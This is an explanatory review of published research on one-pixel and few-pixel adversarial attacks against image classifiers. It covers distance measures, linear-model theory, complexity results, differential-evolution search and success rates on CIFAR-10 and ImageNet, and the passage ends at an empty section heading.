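# Single-pixel and few-pixel adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and how visible they are

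## Pixels, classifiers and ways to measure a change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". In a one-pixel attack, an attacker changes the colour of one pixel, a single dot in the picture's grid, to try to make the classifier return a wrong label. In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may change a small number of pixels. Both belong to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output.

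In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) recoloured one of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture of a dog, and a neural network labelled the result a ship. Other one-pixel changes led the network to label it a truck or a frog. They found a one-pixel change for each of the nine wrong labels the network could give, and each time the network assigned the wrong label a probability close to 100%. Su and colleagues describe pictures this vulnerable as rare.

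A person who looks at those nine pictures still sees a dog. The literature often conflates three separate questions: whether the attack fools the classifier, whether a person notices the dot, and whether someone who notices it would suspect tampering rather than, say, a faulty camera. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* that altering a single pixel can mislead a classifier without perceptibly changing the image, but according to *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024), the pixels that such attacks change are easily visible.

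### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three channels, red, green and blue, and each channel holds a whole number from 0, meaning none of that colour, to 255, the largest value that fits in eight bits. Black is (0, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255), and a pixel can take about 16.8 million colours. A 32×32 image is therefore 3,072 numbers, which are the classifier's whole input.

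The classifiers in this literature are neural networks. The pixel values pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, also called parameters. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. If a network with three classes gives dog a score of 5, cat 3 and ship 1, softmax yields 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest score. An attacker can therefore change the label from dog by getting another class's score slightly above dog's.

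The programming tutorial *One Pixel Attack* changes one pixel in a picture of a deer. Five numbers describe the change: the position (28, 22) and the new colour (216, 0, 0), a strong red. The network's probability for "deer" fell from 99.96% to 95.03%, so the label stayed the same and the attack failed. The odds on "deer", however, fell from about 2,500 to 1 to about 19 to 1. Because softmax works with powers of e, the logarithm of the odds is a better measure than the percentage of how far the scores moved. On that scale, the change took the picture more than half of the way to even odds.

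### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. All three matter for few-pixel attacks.

A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes C(x) for the label the classifier gives picture x, and C\*(x) for the correct label. A targeted adversarial example is then a picture x′, close to x, for which C(x′) = t, where t is a label other than C\*(x) that the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted one needs only C(x′) ≠ C\*(x), so every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the reverse. x′ must stay close to x because, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su,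 2019) explains, a change big enough to turn the picture into a picture of something else would make the new label correct. Changing one pixel in 1,024 is very unlikely to do that.

The attacker is limited by a pixel budget, k, which is the greatest number of pixels they may change. A few-pixel attack, also known as a sparse or L0 attack, has a small k, and the one-pixel attack has k = 1. Each chosen pixel may take any valid colour. Morshed and colleagues express the one-pixel case as a change that is zero everywhere except at one position. For a 32×32 picture, the choice of position and colour gives about 17 billion possible changes. With a budget of two pixels, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰, which is too many to try.

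A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how fast each score would change if any one input value changed slightly. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see what comes back. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) further distinguishes querying the classifier's output from querying the confidence scores of all classes. The method of Su and colleagues needs the probabilities but nothing from inside the network, and they call it both "black-box" and "semi-black-box". Carlini and Wagner point out that a black-box attacker can still use white-box methods by training a substitute network, attacking that network with full knowledge of it, and using the resulting pictures against the original.

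### Counting successes

The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked images whose label changes as the attacker wants. Two studies can report very different rates for the same set of altered pictures, depending on what they count. In their main experiments, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each picture, one for each wrong label, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if any of the nine worked. Suppose they had attacked ten pictures this way, and two of the nine attacks had worked on each of five pictures and none on the other five. The targeted success rate would be 10 out of 90, or 11%, and the untargeted rate would be 5 out of 10, or 50%.

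The success rate also depends on which pictures are counted. Vargas and Su count an attack as successful only if the network labelled the original picture correctly. Without that condition, the network's ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who may choose the easiest wrong label needs to change nothing in 20% of cases.

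Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. If a network classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly and an attack changes the label of 27 of those 90, the attack's success rate is 30% and the network's robust accuracy is 63%. The network may be less robust than that figure suggests, because a better attack might have changed more labels. As Carlini and Wagner explain, attacks can give only an upper bound on robustness, and a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

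### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The dog picture comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each picture is 32×32 pixels, so a dog's head may be only a few pixels across. The usual split, which *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) also follows, uses 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers from each class.

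ImageNet is a far larger database, and researchers mostly use the version with 1,000 classes. Its photographs come in many sizes, so software shrinks or crops each one to a fixed size before it goes into the network. That size is usually about 224×224 pixels, although Su and colleagues used 227×227 for AlexNet, a well-known early network. They made their changes after this step, so the "one pixel" in such an experiment is a pixel of the reduced copy, not of the original photograph.

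One pixel is 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 picture (1 in 1,024) and about 0.002% of an ImageNet picture at 224×224 (1 in 50,176). An attacker therefore has to change 49 times as many pixels on ImageNet to alter the same share of the picture, for example 245 instead of five.

### Three measures of a change

To say how much an altered picture differs from the original, researchers subtract one from the other, value by value, and summarise the differences in a single number. They mostly use one of three summaries:

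- The L0 count is the number of pixels that differ, whatever the size of each difference.
- The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every difference, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L∞ size is the largest change made to any single channel value.

Here are two ways to change a 32×32 colour picture. The first changes one pixel by 150 in each of its three channels, for instance from a dark grey (60, 60, 60) to a light grey (210, 210, 210). The second changes every channel of every pixel by 2.

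| Measure | One pixel moved by 150 | Every pixel moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | 1 | 1,024 |
| L2 size | √(3 × 150²) ≈ 259.8 | √(3,072 × 2²) ≈ 110.9 |
| L∞ size | 150 | 2 |

The first change is about a thousand times smaller than the second by L0 count, but 75 times larger by L∞ size. The two measures disagree because, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains, an L0 limit restricts how many pixels change but not by how much, while an L∞ limit caps each change but lets every pixel move. The L2 comparison falls in between, but very different changes can have the same L2 size. If every value in the picture moved by about 4.7 instead of 2, that faint shift over the whole picture would have the same L2 size as the single light grey dot.

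Published L2 and L∞ sizes depend on the scale used for channel values. Carlini and Wagner rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, which would give the first change in the table an L2 size of 1.02 and an L∞ size of 0.59. Rescaling does not affect the L0 count, but a colour pixel contains three values, so L0 can count either pixels or channel values. The table follows Carlini and Wagner in counting a pixel once if any of its colours differs. Counting channel values separately would give the first change an L0 count of 3.

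The amplitude of a change is how far a pixel moves from its original value, on the 0 to 255 scale unless stated otherwise. The original colour limits the amplitude. A black pixel can move by 255 in every channel, but a mid-grey one can move by only about 128. Papers also differ in how they summarise amplitude across channels. Su and colleagues report the average over the three channels, so a pixel that moves by 200 in red, 10 in green and 0 in blue has an average change of 70 but an L∞ size of 200.

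None of these numbers measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner state that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Su and colleagues nonetheless limited the number of pixels partly as a practical way to make changes harder to perceive. But the pixel count leaves out amplitude, and an attacker who changes only a few pixels usually needs large amplitudes, because a single pixel tends to have little effect on the scores. The result can look like salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, in which isolated pixels at extreme values are scattered over a picture, often because of a transmission error or a faulty sensor.

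## Theory: why changing few pixels takes large changes

The trade-off between the number of changed pixels and their amplitude is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which has no layers and simply adds up its inputs. Take a grey picture with n pixels, and let pixel i have a value xᵢ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each value by a stored weight wᵢ, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

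s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier returns one label if the score s is positive and the other if s is negative. If the original picture has a positive score, that score is the margin, the amount by which the attacker has to lower s to reach the boundary between the two labels.

Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, whatever the other pixels do. An attacker who may change every pixel by at most ε lowers the score most by darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights, each by ε. If no pixel runs out of range, the score falls by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write this as ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixels. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however large the picture is, while the effect on the score grows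 with n, so many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score.

An attacker with a budget of k pixels can set each chosen pixel to any value from black to white. Pixel i can move by at most rᵢ in the direction that lowers the score. If its weight wᵢ is positive, it must get darker, so rᵢ = xᵢ; if wᵢ is negative, it must get brighter, so rᵢ = 1 − xᵢ. Changing the pixel can therefore lower the score by at most |wᵢ|rᵢ, and changing k pixels can lower it by at most the sum of the k largest values of |wᵢ|rᵢ. A heavily weighted pixel is useless to the attacker if it would have to get darker but is already black.

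The attacker must push every chosen pixel to the end of its range to reach that maximum. The score falls in proportion to the distance a pixel moves, so moving it halfway has half the effect but still counts as one changed pixel. Each channel of a colour pixel must also go to one end of its range, so the best colour is always one of eight (black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow). The attack in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* tries only these colours.

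A range of compromises exists between the two kinds of limit. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, limit the overall size of a change, using measures that range from the sum of the changes (p = 1) to the L2 size (p = 2). They use a formula for the best step on a linear score, in which pixels with larger weights move further, until they can move no further. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave their best balance between confining changes to few pixels and making them vary smoothly across the picture.

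### A worked example

Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, all mid-grey at 0.5. Ten of them have weights of size 0.4, the other 990 have weights of size 0.02, and the margin is 2. The sizes of the weights add up to 10 × 0.4 + 990 × 0.02 = 23.8. An attacker who may change every pixel needs to change each one by ε = 2 / 23.8, or about 0.084, which is about 21 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

The ten heavy pixels can also reach the boundary on their own. Each has 0.5 of room, so together they lower the score by 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. But that is exactly the margin, and it takes full black or full white in all ten. At half the amplitude they get halfway, and the attacker has to make up the rest with light pixels, which contribute very little each:

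| Largest change allowed per pixel | On the 0 to 255 scale | Pixels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 102 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 810 |
| 0.084 | 21 | 1,000 |

Reducing the amplitude by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, multiplies the number of pixels the attacker must change by six. The increase is so large because the weights are so uneven. If the same total weight were spread equally, each pixel would have a weight of 0.0238, and the attacker would have to set 169 pixels to full black or white instead of ten. The attack that changes every pixel would still need an amplitude of 0.084.

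Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, turned this into a defence. They measured evenness by dividing the average size of the weights by the largest, which gives 0.06 for the uneven example above and 1 for equal weights. They trained linear classifiers with a penalty on the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size. On spam and malicious PDF files, where the attacker wants to alter as few words or keywords as possible, the classifier trained this way lost accuracy more slowly than the others as the number of alterations grew. They also attacked pictures of handwritten digits so that the classifier labelled a 9 as an 8. Concentrating the change in a few pixels left a salt-and-pepper effect, while spreading it out looked like a slight blur.

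### Where the linear account is only a guide

In a deep network, a pixel's effective weight can change with the input. Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. As one pixel goes from black to white while the others stay fixed, the score follows a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever some ReLU switches on or off. The lowest score can lie at a bend in the middle of the range, where an attacker who tries only black and white would miss it. Going to extremes is therefore a sensible rule of thumb for deep networks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest score.

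The gradient gives the slope of the straight segment on which the picture starts, so it plays the part of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are close enough to linear for the gradient to be a good guide over short distances. They tested this on MNIST, a set of grey 28×28 pictures of handwritten digits, by moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction the gradient indicated. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the explanation. It counts the straight segments in a network's output along different directions, and finds more bends in the direction of such an attack than in a random direction. The two results are compatible, since a score can bend many times and still fall most of the way. But the second result means we can't assume that an original picture and its adversarial version lie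 on the same straight segment.

The linear account is even less reliable for few-pixel attacks, because each pixel may cross half its range or more. The slope at the start of such a change may be a poor predictor of the slope at the end. Su and colleagues measured average changes of 123 to 158 levels in their one-pixel attacks. The linear account predicts large changes like these, but the averages don't show whether each pixel reached an end of its range.

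### Finding the right pixels

With a linear score, the attacker can simply choose the k pixels with the largest |wᵢ|rᵢ. With a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others the attacker changes, and even two pixels allow too many combinations to try. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 32×32 picture and about 2.6 × 10²¹ from a 224×224 picture, not counting the choice of colours.

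Better algorithms probably can't avoid this difficulty in every case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers inputs made of 0s and 1s, like pure black-and-white pictures, and asks whether flipping at most k of them can change the output. For a single-layer linear classifier, the ranking method answers this quickly. For ReLU networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the input's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof encodes a known hard problem in a network. Given points joined by lines, the problem is to pick the fewest points so that every line has a picked point on at least one end.

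Choosing the values can also be hard. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the most damaging values within a fixed range is NP-hard for ReLU networks, even when the attacker doesn't have to choose which inputs to change. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest adversarial change within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. In that proof, the size of a change is the sum of its amplitudes, not the number of pixels changed.

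All these results concern the worst case as networks and inputs grow, so they do not show that any particular photograph is hard to attack. An attacker who changes one pixel and tries only the eight extreme colours can test every possibility on a 32×32 picture with 8,192 queries.

For larger budgets, attackers use approximate methods. A greedy attacker changes the single most effective pixel, then the next most effective, and so on, but *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* warns that a poor early choice can spoil the rest. *SparseFool* (2018) instead replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current picture and minimises the sum of the amplitudes of the changes rather than the number of pixels. To lower a linear score with the smallest sum, the attacker changes the pixel with the largest weight as far as its range allows, then the next, so the change ends up in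 few pixels. This may still be more pixels than necessary, because a pixel of weight 0.4 that can change by only 0.1 comes before a pixel of weight 0.1 that can change by the full range of 1, although the first can lower the score by only 0.04 and the second by 0.1.

Su and colleagues describe the search geometrically. A greyscale picture with three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per pixel. Changing one pixel moves the point along a line parallel to an axis, so a one-pixel attacker searches three lines that cross at the original picture. A two-pixel attacker searches the three planes that each contain two of those lines. In a 32×32 colour picture the space has 3,072 dimensions, and changing one pixel moves the point within a three-dimensional slice of that space, with one dimension per colour channel. An attacker with an amplitude limit searches a small box around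 the picture, free to move in all 3,072 dimensions but only a short way in each.

### Does the number of classes set the number of pixels?

The linear account explains why few-pixel changes are large, but it doesn't give a general figure for how many pixels an attacker must change. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) propose that the attacker needs to change roughly as many input values as there are classes.

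The argument starts with a space divided by flat boundaries. Twenty boundaries can create about a million regions, and changing two coordinates is typically enough to get from any region to any other once there are more than about 250 coordinates to choose from. The attacker looks for a pair of coordinates whose combined effect points toward the correct side of all twenty boundaries, then moves the point in that direction until it has crossed every necessary boundary. Only the direction matters, because the attacker can move the point as far as necessary. In a test with 250 coordinates, the available pairs covered about 35% of the possible combinations of sides, and the share rose quickly towards 100% with more coordinates.

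For a ReLU network with m classes the argument goes as follows:

1. Take the picture to attack and any picture that the network gives the target label. Draw a straight line between them in the space of pictures. As a point moves along it, the network's m scores trace a path made of straight segments.
2. Choose any m input values and freeze all the others. Close to the starting picture, the network turns changes in those m values into changes in the m scores by a linear rule. With as many inputs as outputs, the attacker can almost always run the rule backwards and find the changes that move the scores along the path.
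3. Continue until some ReLU switches and the rule changes, then work out the new rule and go on from there.
4. At the end of the path, the altered picture has exactly the same scores as the target picture. Only the same m values have changed, so the L0 count is still m, however often and however far they moved.

The attacker can get stuck at a switching point, where the rule on each side sends the attacker back to the other. Allowing one more input value to change, for a total of m + 1, fixes this. The steps might also keep getting shorter, so that the attack never finishes. Shamir and colleagues have not ruled this out and list it as an open question. They tested the method on a small network trained on MNIST, which has ten classes. By changing the same 11 of the 784 pixels each time, they turned a 7 into every other digit. They found no successful attack with ten pixels.

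The argument makes the strong assumption that an input value can be any real number. Shamir and colleagues state that the analysis therefore does not apply directly to pictures with grey levels from 0 to 255. Much of the theory's ability to cross the boundary with few pixels depends on values that no picture can contain. In the worked example, if values had no limit, changing one heavy pixel by 5 would lower the score by 0.4 × 5 = 2, enough to cross the boundary. Changing one light pixel by 100 would also be enough. But a mid-grey pixel can change by only 0.5, so the real attacker needs ten heavy pixels.

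The theory still predicts higher counts than researchers have observed. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 it gives 11 input values, which fit into four colour pixels, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it gives 1,001 values, or 334 pixels. Su and colleagues needed only one pixel, and on a version of CIFAR-10 they could push the average picture into about two of the nine wrong classes. The theoretical count is higher because it covers matching all m class scores exactly, for any starting picture, any target and almost any choice of pixels, while an attacker only needs to make one wrong score the highest and can pick the most sensitive pixels. So m + 1 is better read as an estimate of how many values are enough for complete control when those values have no limits. An attack on a real picture may succeed with fewer values or fail with that many.

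Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do keep values between 0 and 1. They prove that, for any classifier, most pictures from at least one class are either already misclassified or close to a picture with another label, provided that the pictures of that class are not too concentrated in one part of the space. When closeness is measured by the number of changed pixels, Shamir and colleagues put the distance in this result at the order of √n, which is about 55 for n = 3,072, up to a constant factor. For CIFAR-10 this bound is weaker than m + 1, and it covers only untargeted attacks. The condition on concentration is also a serious restriction, because natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pictures.

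Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) later proposed a different explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their account, natural images lie on a thin, gently curved sheet inside the space of all images. Training first pulls the boundary between classes close to this sheet, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. A short step off the sheet is then enough to cross the boundary. The model keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but it measures distance by L2 norm and doesn't give the number of pixels an attack must change.

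### Few large changes against many small ones

*Adversarial robustness assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2022) compared the two kinds of limit on CIFAR-10. One attack could change up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels by any amount. The other could change every channel value of every pixel, but by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 levels out of 255. Both were black-box attacks that used the same search algorithm, but the first had to find only five numbers per changed pixel, while the second had to find 3,072 in total. The table gives success rates on 100 pictures for ResNet (a standard image network), CapsNet (a network with an unusual design) and a ResNet given adversarial training (training on attacked pictures).

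| Network | What the limit applies to | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Pixels | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| ResNet | Levels per value | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| CapsNet | Pixels | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% |
| CapsNet | Levels per value | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | Pixels | 22% | 52% | 66% | 86% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | Levels per value | 3% | 12% | 25% | 57% |

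Adversarial training helped a great deal against small changes across the whole picture, the kind used in training, but hardly at all against changes to a few pixels. At a limit of ten, the two attacks had about the same success rate on the ordinary ResNet, but around 17% of the pictures were vulnerable to only one of them.

Kotyan and Vargas report that the attack limited to one level needs only about 12% of the one-pixel attack's perturbation for similar success, but their own averages give 20 to 23%. The mean L2 size was about 39 for the one-level attack and between 172 and 192 for the one-pixel attack, depending on the network. The ranking also depends on the measure. If one adds up the amplitudes instead, the one-level attack comes to more than 1,500 levels per picture, because an L2 size of 39 requires at least that many changes of one level. A change to one colour pixel cannot exceed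 3 × 255 = 765 levels, about half as much. The 12% figure therefore does not establish that small changes everywhere require less total perturbation in general.

They also give a reason for limiting the number of changed pixels or the amplitude of the change rather than its L2 distance. They built a picture at an L2 distance of 356 from the original that a person could no longer recognise. Changing a single pixel from black to white produces a larger L2 distance, 442, but leaves the rest of the picture intact.

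### Why one pixel should matter less in a larger picture

Suppose that each pixel in the worked example becomes a block of 7×7 pixels, the same enlargement as from 32×32 to 224×224, and that the classifier gives each new pixel 1/49 of the old weight. The total weight stays the same, so a change of 0.084 everywhere still reaches the boundary. But changing ten pixels to full black or white now covers only 1/49 of the distance it did before, so the attacker needs to change 490. If the weights instead kept their old average size, as in the ε·m·n formula, a single pixel would have the same effect as before, while the same small change everywhere would have 49 times the effect. In both cases, the effect of a single pixel falls by a factor of 49 relative to that of a small change to the whole picture.

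Pooling layers, which summarise small neighbourhoods inside a network, should have a similar effect. Average pooling over a 2×2 window passes on a quarter of a change to one of the four values. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value, is less predictable because it discards a change that leaves the value below its neighbours but can pass on an unusually large value in full. Pooling also usually comes after layers that have already combined each pixel with its neighbours, and the weights in those layers may have amplified the change.

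The success rates that Su and colleagues report fit the expectation only loosely. Changing one pixel was enough for 16% of ImageNet pictures at 227×227, compared with 23 to 35% on the original CIFAR-10 and 64 to 73% on a version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred and noisy pictures. Resolution may account for only part of the drop, because the networks, number of classes and search methods also differed, and the gap between the two CIFAR-10 results is larger than the gap between the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

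## Experiments that change a single pixel

Su and colleagues knew of only one earlier work that had changed a network's label by altering a single pixel. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) called a pixel critical if changing it alone can make the network give a wrong label, and they estimated how common critical pixels are.

### Pixels picked at random

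Their test changes one random pixel in a fixed way, checks the label, and starts again from the original picture with another random pixel. It involves no search, and an attacker needs only the network's label to run it.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan worked with normalised images, which networks usually take as input. Normalisation shifts and rescales the channel values so that typical ones lie near zero, dark ones are negative and bright ones are positive. The test changes a pixel by keeping the sign of each channel value and replacing its size with a chosen strength, p. A pixel with the normalised values (0.4, −0.7, 0.2) becomes (1, −1, 1) at p = 1 and (100, −100, 100) at p = 100.

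The test used 1,000 pictures from each dataset at strengths p of 1, 5, 10 and 100, leaving out pictures that the network already got wrong. The number of random draws per picture was half its number of pixels, or 512 for CIFAR-10. At p = 1, changing a single pixel was enough to change the label of one picture from automobile to truck and of another from cat to dog. The share of critical pixels grew with p. At p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels drawn from CIFAR-10 pictures were critical on average.

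MNIST digits had fewer critical pixels, probably because most of each picture is plain background. STL-10 also had fewer. Its photographs are 96×96, so each pixel is a smaller part of the picture. In 224×224 ImageNet pictures, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed 50 random pixels at a time, or about 0.1% of the picture.

The 80% figure comes from images with pixel values too extreme for an image file to store. Under the most common normalisation, valid CIFAR-10 values run from about −2 to 2, so p = 100 is about fifty times the value of the brightest white. If the classifier's score were linear, the effect would also be about fifty times as large. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan point out that their stronger changes can leave the valid range, and they then designed a local search that stays inside it but usually changes more than one pixel. The result at p = 100 is therefore closer to the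 theory of Shamir and colleagues, in which values have no limit, than to an attack on a real picture.

At p = 1 the test probably misses critical pixels, because it tries only one new colour per pixel, and under the same normalisation that colour is only about halfway to the end of the range. Su and colleagues wrote that this earlier work had not measured one-pixel changes systematically. That understates the work, which tested 1,000 pictures per dataset, but the test did not establish how often changing one pixel is enough when the new colour must be valid.

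### Searching with differential evolution

Su and colleagues replaced the random draws with differential evolution, a method that keeps a list of candidate solutions and improves it over many rounds, called generations. Each candidate is a one-pixel change written as five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B). A targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 picture goes as follows:

1. Create 400 candidates. Draw the positions evenly from the whole picture, and draw each colour value from a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.
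2. Apply each candidate to a fresh copy of the picture, submit the copy to the network and record the probability of the target label. This probability is the candidate's fitness.
3. For each of the 400 places in the list, make a new candidate, called a child, by combining three existing candidates picked at random.
4. Compare each child with the candidate that holds its place, and keep the one with the higher fitness.
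5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the probability of the target label exceeds 50%, which guarantees that it is the network's answer, or until 100 generations have passed.

Nearly a third of the values drawn from that bell curve fall below 0 or above 255. If the program clips them to the valid range, the search starts with many channels at 0 or 255, where the linear account predicts the best colours will be.

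The standard formula for a child is:

child = x_r1 + F · (x_r2 − x_r3)

Here x_r1, x_r2 and x_r3 are the three random candidates, and F, which Su and colleagues set to 0.5, controls the size of the step. Suppose the candidates are (10, 12, 200, 180, 40), (14, 20, 220, 200, 10) and (12, 10, 200, 240, 30). Half the difference between the last two is (1, 5, 10, −20, −10), so the child is (11, 17, 210, 160, 30). The differences are large while the candidates are scattered over the picture and shrink as the candidates gather around a promising pixel, so the search starts wide and becomes finer.

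Su and colleagues print a plus sign instead of a minus in both the February 2018 version of their paper and a later one. This is almost certainly a misprint, because they call it the usual formula and the method is named after the difference. With a plus sign, the child in the example would be (23, 27, 410, 400, 60), with red and green values far above 255, and the steps would not shrink as the candidates became more alike.

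The attack on ImageNet was untargeted. Its fitness function was the probability of the correct label, which the search tried to lower until it fell below 5%. With 1,000 classes, a label at 4% can still be the network's top prediction, so the last step was to check whether any wrong label had a higher probability.

Successful attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks took 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average, or 31 to 50 generations of the search, and Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels. Testing every extreme colour at every pixel takes 8,192 queries and covers all nine labels at once, but it would miss any success that depends on an intermediate colour.

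### Results on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked AllConv, Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16, three convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. In the main experiment they used 500 pictures per network from a 300,000-picture test set published by the competition website Kaggle. Some pictures in that set are rotated, clipped or blurred, or already contain a few random bad pixels. They also reported results for the original CIFAR-10 test set.

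| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack, Kaggle set | 86.94% | 87.70% | 85.45% |
| Targeted success, Kaggle set | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Untargeted success, Kaggle set | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Average probability of the wrong label | 79.40% | 75.02% | 65.25% |
| Untargeted success of random changes | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Untargeted success, original test set | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

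The success rates on the original test set are between a third and a half of those on the Kaggle set. Blurred pictures and pictures with bad pixels may lie closer to the boundary between two labels, so that one more bad pixel is enough to cross it. But Su and colleagues also describe the attack on the original set as more limited, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference. The hardest network to fool was VGG16 on the Kaggle set and AllConv on the original set. The 23 to 35% range is more relevant to how often one pixel is enough on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

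The Kaggle success rates may be slightly inflated by pictures that the networks mislabelled before the attack. Su and colleagues define the attack for correctly labelled pictures, but describe the 500 pictures only as randomly selected. The networks mislabelled 12 to 15% of unaltered pictures. If all of those counted as successes, the rates among correctly labelled pictures would be 64%, 69% and 57% instead of 69%, 73% and 64%, which is still more than half in each case.

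Some pairs of labels were much easier to confuse than others. Changing one pixel often changed a cat's label to dog but hardly ever to automobile. The pattern was roughly symmetrical, so if many pictures of class A could be changed to label B, many pictures of class B could usually be changed to label A. Ships were an exception on NiN, where it was easy to change a ship's label to another class but hard to get other pictures labeled as ships. The other two networks did not show this asymmetry.

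### How much the search adds to luck

For comparison, Su and colleagues tried 100 one-pixel changes on each picture, choosing the pixel and colour at random, and counted a success if any of them fooled the classifier. This worked on about half the pictures for AllConv, 42% for NiN and 16% for VGG16. Effective changes therefore can't be very rare for AllConv. If only 0.7% of all one-pixel changes to a picture work, 100 random tries have about an even chance of finding one.

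That reading depends on the number of tries, which the paper reports inconsistently. It gives 100 tries per picture but also lists 80,000 evaluations for both the random test and differential evolution. One hundred tries on each of 500 pictures would be 50,000 evaluations, while differential evolution needed 12,400 or more for a single successful attack. Differential evolution's advantage, which ranges from 19 percentage points on AllConv to 48 on VGG16, may therefore come partly from using more evaluations rather than choosing them better.

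The VGG16 result is also only one percentage point above that network's ordinary error rate of 14.55%. If the test pictures included ones that VGG16 already got wrong, random changes may have fooled it on hardly any others. On AllConv and NiN, the success rate of random changes was far above the ordinary error rate, so the conclusion that effective pixels are common is safer there.

### How far the pixel moves

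Su and colleagues measured the average change per colour channel of the attacked pixel. It was 100 levels for AllConv, 114 for NiN, 115 for VGG16 and 101 for AlexNet, the network they attacked on ImageNet.

Setting each channel to 0 or 255 with equal probability would change it by 127.5 levels on average, whatever its original value, because the distances to the two ends always add up to 255. Replacing a random channel value with another random value would change it by only about 85 levels on average. The measured changes all lie between these two figures. They are large, but the averages alone do not show how often the search chose colours at the ends of the range.

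Su and colleagues argue that because changing one pixel can be enough to fool a classifier, their results weaken Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many small changes add up to a large effect. But that explanation is about attacks that can change each value only slightly. Changing one pixel by 100 levels or more in each channel can by itself have a large effect on a nearly linear score, so the same explanation applies to both kinds of attack.

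### Why the published success rates differ

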